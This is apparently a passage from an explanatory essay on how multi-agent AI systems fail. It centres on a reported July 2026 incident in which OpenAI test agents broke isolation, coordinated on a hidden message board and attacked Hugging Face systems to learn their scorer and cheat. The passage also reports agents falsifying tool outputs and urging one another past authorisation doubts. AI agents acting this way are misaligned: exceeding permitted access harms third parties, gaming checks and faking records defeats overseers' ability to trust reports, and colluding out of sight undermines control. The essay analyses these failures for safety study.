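*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private and act for different people. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure types (lost conversation history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise when each agent has its own context, but some other failures occur only in teams with separate contexts.

Most of these traces come from benchmarks, where a wrong answer or unfinished task is easy to see. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) instead studied a system in regular use and looked for failures that had triggered no alarm. People found them hours to months later. The system's catch rate for these failures was zero by definition, and the number still undiscovered cannot be determined from the study.

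### Agents that did not stay isolated

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into publicly used systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

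OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it quickly, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

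Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored their answers, so they could make cheating look legitimate.

The voting proofs assume that agents answer a given question independently, and the agents' messages to one another violated that assumption. A designer can test isolated agents to measure the errors that come from shared training, but those measurements no longer describe a group whose members respond to one another's posts. In one example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated over whether an action was authorised, and another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

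The messages may not have been the only cause of the near-unanimity. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so many might have made the same choice if each had received the same information separately. Agents that had looked for ways to cheat were also more likely to find the board. Nobody ran a comparison to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a majority vote among those 533 agents would have approved the attack.

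The agents' cooperation also undermined the accept-and-redo formula, which gives every attempt the same chance of passing. Agents shared what they learned about the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn more. When agents cooperate this way, each rejected attempt can make a later one more likely to pass. These agents gained nothing from cooperating, because OpenAI's scorer did not apply the extra test they were trying to defeat.

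Agents also falsified some of the records that a checker would read. Wijk and colleagues found false tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not exclude deception. The main counts are probably about right, since the messages and transcripts could be compared, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

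The people overseeing OpenAI's agents also failed to connect the evidence in time. One team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI did not identify its agents' role in the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

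The agents in this incident were strong. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and some copies could use tools and work for days. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The agents in the Towers of Hanoi run had no means of contacting one another, so the incident provides little evidence of what such agents would do.

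It does show that giving agents separate tasks and contexts may not isolate them if they share other systems. The Bun port had a harmless version of the same problem. Within minutes of starting, agents working in the same copy of the code were hiding and undoing one another's changes. Sumner restricted the commands they could use and split the agents among four copies of the code, but the 16 agents in each copy could still affect one another's files.
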